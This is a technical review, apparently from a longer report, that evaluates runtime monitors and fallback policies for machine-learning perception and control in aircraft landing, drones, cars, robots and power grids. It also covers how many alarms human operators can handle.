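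Guerin and colleagues tested a simple monitor of a classifier's features on CIFAR-10 images, some with altered brightness. The monitor caught 23% of the errors but also rejected 23% of all images, so it did no better than rejecting images at random.

The comparison slightly disadvantages the ODD monitor, whose purpose is to enforce the operating conditions. The metric penalizes it for rejecting correct detections from outside the landing cone, although the specification excludes such images. But among the images that passed the ODD check, the other two monitors still rejected 26% and caught 33% of the errors.

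Rejecting any image on which the detector draws no box may catch many of the errors. The detector had a precision of 0.869 (the share of its boxes that were correct) and a recall of 0.781 (the share of runways it found), which implies about 0.9 boxes per image. It must therefore have drawn no box on at least a tenth of the images. Since every image contained a runway, this rule would catch about half of all errors and never reject a correct answer, though the monitors may already have caught some of those errors. The estimate is rough, because a recall of 0.781 implies errors on at least 21.9% of the images, slightly more than the reported 20.2%.

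Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Corrupted images

In a second test, the team added brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or noise to the same images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor cannot detect such changes, so the team tested only the other two monitors. The table shows five of the 15 settings.

| Corruption | Error rate without monitors | OOD safety gain | OOD availability cost | OMS safety gain | OMS availability cost |
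|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.666 | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Medium defocus blur | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.047 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor accounted for most of the rejections. In six settings it let no errors through, but it rejected every image in five of them and 99.8% in the sixth. Rejecting nearly everything is sensible under heavy noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of images. Under medium defocus blur, however, the detector was right on 58% of images, and the monitoring layer rejected all of those correct answers.

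In light fog, the OOD monitor rejected 40% of the images but caught only 37% of the errors, slightly fewer than random rejection would. It can detect fog but can't identify which foggy images the detector will get wrong. It also caught few errors under medium frosted blur, probably because this blur changes the four image properties less.

The OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors under heavy noise. One likely reason is that it has no logits to check when the detector misses the runway and draws no box.

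Dario and colleagues expect OMS monitors to handle adversarial inputs but did not test any attacks, so their results cover two of the three causes of failure that a full monitoring layer has to address.

### Detection with few false alarms

The runway layer rejected 39% of the detector's correct answers. *TERMon* tests a much stricter limit on false alarms. Its monitor learns a normal range for each of eight numbers, separately for each predicted class, and raises an alarm if any number falls outside its range. On a CIFAR-10 network with 84% accuracy, it flagged 1.03% of ordinary images.

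| Input | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 1.03% |
| House numbers | 13.6% |
| Strongest fog | 15.3% |
| Strongest contrast change | 76.2% |
| Successful attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD) | 16.1% |
| Successful attacks with the fast gradient sign method | 1.3% |

The monitor missed 84% of successful PGD attacks, and its detection rate for the fast gradient sign method was barely above the false-alarm rate. The attackers knew the network but did not try to evade the monitor, so an adaptive attack would probably escape detection more often. A more complex detector did not help. The Mahalanobis distance on the same eight values flagged 4.9% of the house-number images, and adding 224 more values from inside the network raised this only to 5.4%.

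*TERMon* was much better at detecting damage to the network itself. The tests flipped random bits in the stored weights to imitate memory faults. Faults that left accuracy unchanged caused almost no extra alarms, but when a fault cut accuracy by 50 percentage points or more, the monitor flagged 88% of images on average.

Such faults persist, so the device can wait for several alarms before it responds. At 30 images a second, a 1.03% false-alarm rate means one false alarm about every three seconds. If false alarms were independent, requiring four alarms among six consecutive images would reduce this to one about every three and a half days. False alarms in video would not be independent, however, and waiting does not help against an attack that needs only one image.

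### Tests that include the fallback

Once an alarm can trigger a fallback, a single rejected image may change everything that happens afterwards. The general definitions by Guerin and colleagues therefore add up a safety score R_S and a mission score R_M over all later moments. They compare the model alone (f), the model with its monitor (f, m) and a model that is always right (f*), averaged over possible situations:

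SG = E[R_S(f, m) − R_S(f)]

RH = E[R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m)]

AC = E[R_M(f) − R_M(f, m)]

Under this definition, a monitor can have a negative safety gain if its false alarms trigger dangerous actions.

Guerin and colleagues applied both versions to a simulated car. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its detector finds a person in its path. The monitor checks image contrast and whether the detector's boxes are consistent from frame to frame. The car also brakes when the monitor raises an alarm. The team ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

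| What the team measured | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual frames, the monitor caught 76% of the errors with a low availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. That availability cost means about 14 false alarms in a run of 220 frames, and a single one stopped the car for the rest of the run. A car that could resume driving would lose less time. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes braking look safer than it would be in traffic.

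False alarms can also reduce safety. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studied a drone that has to choose a landing area from an aerial image. A network proposes several areas, and a monitor checks each one by running the network again at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

On images with shifted pixels, this monitor rejected 70% of the unsafe areas and 14% of the safe ones. Adding two checks for uncertain pixels, one of which used Monte Carlo dropout, raised these rates to 82% and 27%. The monitor's safety gain, measured by the danger of the final landing spot on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.134 to 0.053. Rejecting a safe area can mean that the drone lands in a worse one or uses its parachute. The checks also increased the monitoring time from about 2 seconds to 42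 seconds per image.

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing all three functions, in simulated electricity networks. It uses an ensemble with dropout to estimate the epistemic uncertainty of a learned controller. When the uncertainty is too high, a slower controller based on mathematical optimisation takes over. The simulations include unusual demand and weather, sensor noise, and attackers who falsify sensor readings.

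Uncertainty rose under most of these conditions and generally increased as the attacks grew stronger. Zhang also compared the uncertainty score with standard OOD scores. Its AUROC was 0.971 to 0.986, depending on the number of networks, compared with 0.976 for the nearest-neighbour distance. But its rank correlation with the controller's loss in performance was 0.61, compared with −0.17 for the nearest-neighbour distance. Two scores can therefore detect unusual conditions about equally well but differ greatly in how well they indicate which conditions reduce performance.

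This still doesn't test a complete monitoring layer, because it relies on one uncertainty score to detect every kind of problem, and the simulated attackers tried to mislead the controller without also trying to keep that score low. Zhang set the switching threshold using changes in demand, solar power and prices, so it may not suit falsified readings. The fallback controller also uses the measured state of the network, so false readings could mislead both controllers.

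Other work connects a single monitor to a fallback. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, uses a monitor's collision warnings to trigger braking in a driving simulator. BROAD covers several kinds of anomaly but has no fallback. No published evaluation appears to combine separate monitors for uncertainty, shift and attacks and test them with a fallback in operation.

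| Test | Uncertainty estimate | Shifted inputs | Attacks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | No | Yes | No | No |
| *TERMon* | Only output confidence | Yes | Yes, not adaptive | No |
| Simulated car | No | Yes | No | Braking |
| Drone landing | Yes | Yes | No | Parachute |
| Electricity network | Yes | Yes | Yes, not aimed at the monitor | Second controller |

### What a test of the whole layer would need

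A full test would run the complete system through whole landings or journeys, because tests on separate images cannot measure the effects of repeated alarms. It should include ordinary conditions, ambiguous scenes, shifts and attacks, with all thresholds fixed beforehand on other data. Engineers should report results for each condition separately, then weight them by how often each condition occurs in service. An average over equally sized groups could hide a serious weakness. For example, in the comparison by Azeem and colleagues, one detector had the highest AUROC on noisy digits, 0.89, but an AUROC of about 0 on digits with inverted colours.

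Attackers in the test should know how the whole monitoring layer works. Some should try to cause an accident without triggering an alarm, and others to force the system into its fallback. They should also attack the monitors' inputs, such as the satellite position that an ODD monitor uses. Al-Eryani points out that existing safety guarantees for imperfect monitors assume random errors, whose frequency engineers can measure. An attacker who controls a monitor's inputs may be able to make it fail every time.

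Tests should measure detection time separately. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) evaluates robot monitors by their false-alarm rate and by how soon they detect a failure. Its average detection time includes only detected failures, so a monitor that catches one failure early and misses the rest would look fast. A test should therefore also report the share of failures missed, and count an alarm as a miss if it comes too late for the fallback to work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a deadline for the response to each monitored condition, which would determine when an alarm is too late. It also warns that monitors can fail because of outdated information or service interruptions, so some test runs should delay a monitor or switch it off.

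An evaluation of combined monitoring needs to compare the full system with the model without monitors, the best single monitor, and the fallback used all the time. Comparing it with a layer that rejects the same share of outputs at random would show whether the monitors select errors or merely reject many of them. Removing one monitor at a time would show what each contributes. If the fallback hands cases to a person, the test also has to include real operators and their workload.

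Finally, the test needs enough runs. In the car simulations, the monitor prevented about four of eight accidents. With so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the share it prevents runs from 16% to 84%. Engineers would need about 3,000 independent landings without a dangerous undetected error to show with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than one landing in a thousand. No number of landings can provide the same assurance against attacks, because an attacker who finds one input that works can use it again.

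## Fallback policies and the rule for switching

When the supervisory layer rejects an output, the system still has to act, and the fallback may be worse than the rejected output, as it sometimes was in the drone tests. Engineers therefore have to choose the fallback as carefully as they choose the monitor.

### Five kinds of fallback

The main options are listed here roughly in order of how much function the system loses.

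- Another sensor or model can continue the same task. An aircraft might take its position from satellite navigation instead of the camera. Little is lost if the substitute is accurate enough and does not fail under the same conditions.
- In a restricted mode, the model keeps control within tighter limits. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a rover that can travel at about 3 metres per second. Near an obstacle, the software limits it to 1.5 metres per second, and closer still to 1.
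- A simpler verified controller can replace the model. It may be slower or less efficient, but engineers can analyse its behaviour mathematically.
- The system can refuse to answer. This suits a medical classifier whose cases can wait for a doctor. It does not suit a steering controller, because the vehicle keeps moving while nobody steers it.
- A controlled stop ends the task. A car can pull over and a drone can land. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, so its closest equivalent is to break off the landing and climb away.

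The order also depends on how long the fallback lasts. Refusing one camera image at 30 images a second causes a delay of a thirtieth of a second, while an hour in a restricted mode may be far more disruptive.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is a design that lets an untrusted controller run a system while a trusted one is available to take over. The untrusted controller, called the performance controller, works well but has no safety guarantee. The trusted controller is simple and safe, and a monitor chooses between the two. Engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers without shutting the system down.

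Nesti and colleagues built one for a rotary inverted pendulum, a pole that swings freely on the end of a motor-driven arm. The safety requirement is to keep the pole upright. The performance controller is a small neural network, and the safe controller multiplies each deviation from the upright position by a fixed number. The system repeats the following steps:

1. Sensors measure the angles of the arm and the pole, and the software calculates how fast each is changing. These four numbers form the state x.
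2. The network receives the state and returns a motor command.
3. The monitor checks that the command has arrived on time and calculates an instability index, xᵀPx. The matrix P describes an ellipsoid around the upright position, inside which the safe controller should be able to recover.
4. If the index is below 1, the motor follows the network. When the index reaches 1, the safe controller takes over.
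5. The network regains control only after the index has fallen below 0.1.

The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and a new motor command is due every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds, which leaves almost no margin. The timing check matters because even a correct command can make the pole fall if it arrives late.

The design works only if the safe controller can still recover at the moment of switching. One bad command could move the pole from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one before the next check, so the monitor should predict the next state and test that instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they saw no failures caused by the omission in their experiments. They also simulated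 starting from points on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%, and the safe controller recovered from every point tested, though they acknowledge that such sampling is not a proof.

The same condition limits how late an aircraft can reject a landing. At 70 metres per second on a 3-degree path, the aircraft descends about 3.7 metres each second. If it needs 15 metres to stop descending and the monitor needs two seconds to confirm an alarm, the problem must appear while the aircraft is at least 22 metres up. Giving a pilot five more seconds to decide would raise this minimum height to about 41 metres.

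The pendulum's monitor measures the physical result, so it responds in the same way whether the network's mistake comes from unfamiliar data, a software fault or an attack. But this requires trustworthy measurements of the state. In a camera-based landing, the model itself estimates the aircraft's position relative to the runway, so the system needs either another way to measure position or monitors that check the model. Nesti and colleagues suggest combining uncertainty estimation, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and adversarial detection for this purpose, but leave it to future work.

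*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company's paper about its own product, traces the use of Simplex in flight control and spacecraft. It argues that a model's confidence can count as evidence but should never be the final check. The attacks on uncertainty estimates described earlier support this view.

### A rule based on expected cost

Where no physical index separates safe states from unsafe ones, engineers can compare the expected costs of accepting and rejecting an output. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, C_E the cost of acting on a wrong output, and C_F the expected cost of the fallback. If a correct output costs nothing, accepting costs p × C_E on average, while switching costs C_F. The system should therefore switch when

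p × C_E > C_F, or equivalently p > C_F / C_E

If an error has a loss of 100 and the fallback has a loss of 4, the threshold for switching is a 4% chance of error. The system should accept an output with a 3% chance of being wrong, because its expected loss is 3, and use the fallback at 6%, where the expected loss would be 6.

The expected loss from switching to a fallback has to include the fallback's own errors. If a serious error has a loss of 100, the delay from switching has a loss of 2, and the fallback makes a serious error 2% of the time, the expected loss is 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4. This loss changes with the situation. Stopping a car may be more dangerous in a motorway tunnel than on an empty street, and fog that makes a camera model unreliable may also affect a backup camera. When several fallbacks are available, the system should choose the one with the lowest expected loss.

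The rule also needs a probability of error, which neither an energy score nor a p-value provides. Engineers can estimate it by grouping labelled images by monitor score and measuring the error rate in each group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error rate is below 4%, they need at least 74 independent images from that group with no errors.

In the runway experiment, the detector was wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors accepted. If a wrong detection carries a loss of 100 and the fallback a loss of 4, accepting such an image has an expected loss of 17.7, so the system should use the fallback every time. The detector would be useful only if better monitors could pick out a group of images on which its error rate is below 4%.

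### Why the cost rule fails under attack

The error probability p is a frequency among inputs that nobody chose for their effect on the model. Suppose 1% of the images with a certain monitor score lead to errors, and each error has a loss of 100. The rule accepts all of these images because their expected loss is only 1. An attacker with a copy of the system can search for an image with the same score that the model gets wrong, and submit it. The estimate for that image is still 1%, so the rule accepts it even though the output is certain to be wrong.

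Engineers could add the probability of an attack to the calculation. If there is a 5% chance that an image comes from an attacker, and such attacks succeed 90% of the time, the expected cost of accepting rises from 1 to

0.95 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.05 × 0.90 × 100 = 5.45

This exceeds 4, so the system should switch. But past data give little support for the 5%, because attackers can choose when to act and can change their methods once they know the rule.

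When there is independent evidence of an attack, such as an invalid signature on an image, it seems safer to compare the worst outcomes of accepting the output and using the fallback. Accepting the output could lead to a loss of 100. The fallback's worst outcome is its loss at the worst moment an attacker could choose, which may be well above its average of 4. If the fallback uses the same compromised data, it may offer no protection.

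### Preventing repeated switching

With a single threshold, small fluctuations can make the system switch back and forth. If the estimated error probability varies between 3.9% and 4.1%, on either side of the threshold, a system that processes 30 images a second could change controllers many times a second, although the two options have almost the same expected loss. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable.

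Hysteresis prevents this by using one threshold to leave the model and a stricter one to return to it. The pendulum system switches to the fallback at an index of 1 and returns to the model at 0.1. The cost rule gives a similar result once it includes the cost of switching. Suppose leaving the fallback and later re-entering it costs 10. At an error probability of 3%, the model saves 1 per decision compared with the fallback, so it must stay in control for at least 10 decisions to recover that cost. At 1%, it saves 3 per decision and must stay in control for at least 4 decisions.

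A minimum hold time, which keeps the system in its fallback for a few seconds after each alarm, has a similar effect. It should delay only the return to the model. If it also delayed the switch to the fallback, an attacker could wait until the system returned to the model, then attack before it could switch back to the fallback.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose blending the two controllers instead of switching between them:

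action = (1 − λ) × model's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ on the safe controller's command rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. For example, if λ is 0.25, a model command of 2 metres per second and a safe command of 0 combine to move the robot at 1.5 metres per second. Blending the commands is mainly meant to help controllers that learn while they operate, because abruptly replacing their action gives them little information about how to avoid the next replacement.

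Blending works well for quantities such as speed, but the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the model steers left around a tree and the safe controller steers right, the average steers the vehicle into the tree. Some choices, such as whether to land, have no useful middle option. Blending does not fully replace abrupt switching, which Cao and colleagues keep for some safety checks.

### Setting the threshold from critical cases

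Zhang set the switching threshold for an electricity-network controller using the cases that the fallback most needs to catch, which avoids estimating error probabilities or costs. Zhang ran the learned controller on separate calibration data and compared it with a reference controller. A state counted as critical if the learned controller did much worse, either by breaking more network limits or by earning a lower reward. The threshold is a low quantile of the uncertainty scores of these critical states. With 200 critical states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, about 20 would score below the threshold and the other 180 would trigger the fallback.

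| Permitted miss rate | Test episodes that used the fallback | Excess limit violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The last column measures violations by their cost relative to the reference controller in critical states. The stricter setting removed another 6 percentage points of this excess but used the fallback in another 14.3% of episodes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the drawbacks of using the fallback, which the quantile rule ignores. The rule also doesn't limit how many harmless states trigger a switch. In these tests, which included many unusual conditions, the learned controller ran without the fallback in only a quarter to two-fifths of episodes.

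Zhang had to set the threshold separately for each trained model because their raw uncertainty scores were not comparable.

### A robot that learns to walk without its camera

A fallback may itself need training. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a four-legged robot that normally uses a depth camera to climb platforms and jump over gaps. When the camera is unreliable, the robot continues using only internal measurements, such as joint positions and body rotation.

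The team first trained a controller in simulation with an exact map of the ground, which they hid at random so that the controller also learned to walk without it. They then trained a second controller to imitate the first using camera images. The second controller estimates the features the first would have obtained from the map, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Another part of the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether to use the camera. Once the score falls below 0.5, the robot ignores the camera until the score reaches at least 0.8.

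Wang and colleagues chose an abrupt switch over blending because the first controller had always received either all of the map features or none, so partly suppressed features would themselves have been unfamiliar inputs.

They then corrupted the camera images heavily in simulation and ran 100 test episodes on each type of ground. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings.

| Controller | Rough flat ground | Uphill | Downhill | Up stairs | Down stairs |
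|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training without the map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training without the map, but no switch | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Full system | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Most of the improvement came from training the fallback. The full system, which adds the uncertainty estimate and the switch, raised success by another 4 to 22 percentage points. The comparison left out gaps and high platforms, because a robot cannot prepare for them without seeing them. If the camera fails just before a jump, walking blindly may be no safer than trusting the camera, and the robot would have to stop.

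On the real robot, nearly all tests with covered, dazzled or otherwise disturbed cameras succeeded, with five trials per condition. The exception was strong motion blur on stairs, where success fell to 60% at 0.5 metres per second and 40% at 1 metre per second. The switch trained on corruptions the team had designed and also rejected two unseen kinds, but the team acknowledges that the uncertainty estimate is not a calibrated probability. Uncertainty also rose sharply during normal jumps, when the edge of the gap left the camera's view, so a simple limit on uncertainty could have cut off a working camera in mid-air.

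### Choosing a fallback with a language model

All of these systems use a fallback that engineers chose in advance, but sometimes the right fallback depends on understanding the scene. For example, a delivery drone may be able to land accurately on a site covered in burning debris, but it should go elsewhere. A large language model might recognise the danger, although it may respond too slowly for a moving vehicle.

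*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the work between a fast and a slow stage. The fast stage converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of normal operation. It runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than a query to GPT-4 over the internet. At that ratio, a query takes about 18 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres per second to travel 180 metres.

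If the fast stage detects an anomaly, a language model decides whether it is harmless and, if not, which of several recovery areas the drone should fly to. Meanwhile, the flight controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach every recovery area or continue the original task. This extends the Simplex condition from one fallback at one moment to several fallbacks throughout the wait. The guarantee assumes a known upper limit on the language model's response time. If a network fault delays the answer beyond that limit, the drone needs a default choice.

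*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before any alarm. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, and the system stores their positions. A language model also lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". When a monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner searches for a path to one of the stored places. It avoids any area whose description is closer to a listed danger than descriptions of safe scenes usually are. A robot could therefore treat a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard.

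The next table compares this method with asking a language model directly whether a described scene is safe. It gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe scenes and the share of safe scenes that each method classifies correctly. The first three rows show results for FORTRESS with different embedding models, which convert text into numbers.

| Method | Boat scenes | Vehicle scenes | Real robot |
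|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Direct question to o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A different version of FORTRESS did best in each of the three comparisons, beating o3-mini each time, but no single version won all three. Engineers would therefore need labelled examples from their own setting to choose a version. On the real robot's data, the best version recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and wrongly rejected 2% of safe ones, while o3-mini recognised 95% and wrongly rejected 20%. If missing a hazard is much worse than taking a detour, o3-mini might be preferable whenever there is time to wait for its slower response.

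### Matching the response to the cause

Hodge and colleagues describe a plan for monitor alerts that covers the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to fix the problem. The table applies this approach to a camera-based landing. The attribution methods discussed earlier would identify the suspected cause, and some responses would also involve the pilot.

| Suspected cause | Immediate response | Follow-up |
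|---|---|---|
| Dirty or defocused lens | Use a second camera | Clean or replace the lens |
| Fog | Use a sensor that works in fog, or break off the landing | Add foggy images to the training data if the system should handle fog |
| Aircraft outside the landing cone | Use conventional guidance to correct the path, or break off the landing | Find out why the aircraft left the cone |
| Unfamiliar runway marking | Use another source of position | Label the images and retrain the detector |
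| Ambiguous image | Wait for another image if there is time | Consider a sharper camera |
| Altered image data | Ignore every output that depends on the camera data | Save the evidence and isolate the source |
| Printed patch near the runway | Use instruments that do not rely on the ground's appearance | Inspect the site and warn other aircraft |
| Silent or outdated monitor | Treat the output as unchecked and use the fallback | Restore the monitor and check its version |
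| Unknown | Choose a fallback that is safe for every plausible cause | Save the evidence before deciding on a cause |

Uncertainty about the cause of a problem can change which fallback is best. Suppose switching to a second camera has a loss of 2 if the cause is a dirty lens, but 100 if it is a patch that fools both cameras. Switching to other instruments has a loss of 4 in either case. If q is the probability of a patch, the second camera has an expected loss of 2 + 98q, which is below 4 only if q is below about 2%. Even a weak suspicion of an attack can therefore justify using the other instruments, although they are the worse choice for a dirty lens.

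### Forced fallback

An attacker may want the system to reject good outputs. In a forced fallback, the attacker triggers alarms until the system slows down, stops or hands control to a weaker component. This can be easier than causing an undetected error, because the attacker doesn't have to fool the model or hide from the monitors.

Zhang's results suggest that the electricity network could have this weakness, because false sensor readings generally raised the uncertainty score. Attackers could disable the learned controller by making the readings more unusual. Such an attack might need little skill, as the rover test shows. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds and then had to wait for an operator's acknowledgement. Stopping was the right response, but someone could keep the rover from finishing its route by repeatedly throwing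 boxes in front of it.

One defence is to start with a mild response. In a simulated attack on the rover, the team doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller limited the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course without a full stop. A system can reserve a full stop for alarms that persist or dangers that a milder fallback has not removed, as long as it can still recover after the delay.

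Engineers can also require two monitors to agree before the system takes a disruptive fallback action. An attacker then has to trigger both monitors to force the fallback, but has to evade only one to cause an undetected error. If either monitor can trigger the fallback alone, the reverse is true. As a compromise, one alarm can trigger a minor restriction, while a stop requires two. The monitors should use different sensors, since otherwise one altered image may trigger both.

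The data and software behind the fallback need protection too. On the rover, the monitor and safe controller run separately from the neural network, have no internet access and use only a laser scanner. An attacker who takes over the network's software therefore cannot directly change the measurements the monitor receives, although someone could still place an object in front of the scanner.

If operators raise the alarm threshold after many false alarms, an attacker could cause harmless alarms until the threshold is high enough to let a dangerous input through. It is safer to keep the threshold fixed during an incident, return to the model automatically once independent checks have passed, and treat an unusual number of fallbacks as possible evidence of an attack.

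Counting alarms across many vehicles matters because one object can affect all of them. If a printed sign sends 1,000 cars a day into a fallback with a loss of 4 per car, the daily loss is 4,000, the same as 40 errors with a loss of 100 each. The loss per car may also rise when many cars use the fallback at once, for example if they all stop on the same road. When several aircraft abort their landings at an airport at the same time, they all need enough fuel and airspace to try again, so planners have to provide for simultaneous fallbacks as well as isolated ones.

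## What the human operator sees and decides

Some fallbacks hand the decision to a person, such as a pilot who takes control or a doctor who reads a scan that the model rejected. This helps only if the person has the time and information to do better than the model. Even when the law requires human oversight, an overloaded operator cannot provide it effectively.

### Three roles

People can work with a supervisory layer in three roles. A driver or pilot takes over within seconds. A reviewer works through a queue of rejected cases over minutes or hours. An engineer watches trends over days or weeks and decides whether to recalibrate a monitor or retrain the model. Because they have such different amounts of time, they need different displays. The table lists what each display could contain.

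| Item | Person taking over | Reviewer | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected cause | A few words, such as "camera blocked" | The likely cause and the main alternatives | Alarms grouped by cause, place and model version |
| Confidence | Whether to ignore the model's output | How often the model is wrong on cases with this score | Error rates and their margins of error |
| Evidence | The live view and the instruments that still work | The original input, with normal cases for comparison | Plots over time, with samples of accepted and rejected inputs |
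| Time left | A countdown to the automatic fallback | A deadline for each case | The date when errors may exceed their limit |
| Default action | Stop the car or break off the landing | Pass the case to another reviewer | Restrict the conditions in which the model runs |

The default action is what happens if nobody responds. A rejected scan should not count as approved just because its deadline has passed. If an engineer ignores a drift alarm for two weeks, the layer should not keep running the model as before. Defaults matter more when people are further from the system. EASA (2026), for example, has extended its draft guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

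### Hand-over time

UN Regulation 157 sets exact times for a hand-over. It covers cars that steer and control their own speed on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a version that allows speeds up to 130 km/h came into force in January 2023. The text from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, calls the request for the driver to take over a transition demand. For an unexpected event, the process has four steps:

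1. The car issues the demand as soon as it detects a problem such as bad weather or missing lane markings.
2. It keeps driving and turns off any film or game on its built-in displays.
3. It makes the warning stronger after 4 seconds at the latest.
4. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

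At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in the 10 seconds after requesting that the driver take over, and another 160 metres if it then brakes to a stop at about 4 m/s². It therefore has to drive safely for more than 500 metres without the driver's help. If the supervisory layer issued the request because it had judged the camera model unreliable, a second fallback has to steer in the meantime. After a severe failure, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

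The regulation also requires the car to check in advance that the driver could respond, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who responds only by taking hold of the wheel must also appear attentive, for example by looking at the road, before the system switches off.

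The 10 seconds are a minimum wait, and drivers may need longer to take over safely. A driver may be holding the wheel and looking ahead without yet understanding the problem. IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides an operator's response into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Engineers could time these stages separately with real operators, because a display that names the suspected cause might shorten diagnosis without helping operators notice the alarm sooner.

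### How many alarms one person can handle

A reviewer has more time for each case but may receive too many. The earlier example of rare foggy images assumed one harmful input in a thousand, 90% detection and 5% false alarms. At those rates, a system that processes 10,000 inputs a day would send the reviewer 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives the limits in ISA-18.2, an alarm standard from the International Society of Automation. For one operator position, about 150 alarms a day, or one every 10 minutes, is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 a day is the most that is manageable. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that IEC 62682 also sets a maximum long-term average of 12 an hour, or 288 a day. The example produces 509 a day, well over both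 maximums.

These limits come largely from companies' practical experience, and they may not suit every kind of alarm. Hollifield points out that an operator can restart a stopped pump quickly, but finding out why a tank with three inlets and three outlets is too full can take so long that the operator handles only a few such alarms in an hour. Deciding whether fog or an attack made an image look strange seems more like diagnosing the tank than restarting the pump.

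The next table shows how the example changes if engineers reduce the false-alarm rate and detection somehow stays at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | All alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 509 | 1.8% |
| 2.9% | 290 | 299 | 3.0% |
| 1.4% | 140 | 149 | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 19 | 47% |

Even at the acceptable rate of about 150 alarms a day, 94% would be false. A stricter threshold would also miss more harmful inputs. *TERMon*, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, missed most successful attacks.

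Daily averages can also hide short periods of overload. In one example from Hollifield, a plant averaged 138 alarms a day over a week, but 118 of the week's alarms arrived within 40 minutes and another 134 within 30 minutes. If an operator can handle at most 10 alarms in 10 minutes, about 182 of these would have gone unanswered. Monitors are likely to produce similar bursts because fog affects many images in a row. If fog raised the false-alarm rate in the example to 50% for an hour, the reviewer would receive about 35 alarms every 10 minutes.

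Hollifield says an alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. A layer that discards one camera frame and waits for the next therefore does not need to alert anyone. The layer can also combine repeated alarms from one landing into a single case. In 15 projects at power plants, Hollifield's employer found that 52% of alarms came from sensors that switched rapidly on and off. Short delays and separate thresholds for starting and ending an alarm usually fixed this, much as hysteresis prevents repeated switching between a model and its fallback.

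The engineer who watches trends can rank alarms by frequency to find their main sources. Hollifield reports that 10 to 30 individual alarms often account for 60% to 80% of the total. However, grouping alarms can hide a rare threat. If the layer puts 200 foggy images into one case and an attacker has altered one of them, a reviewer who looks at a few examples will probably miss it.

### How people judge deferred cases

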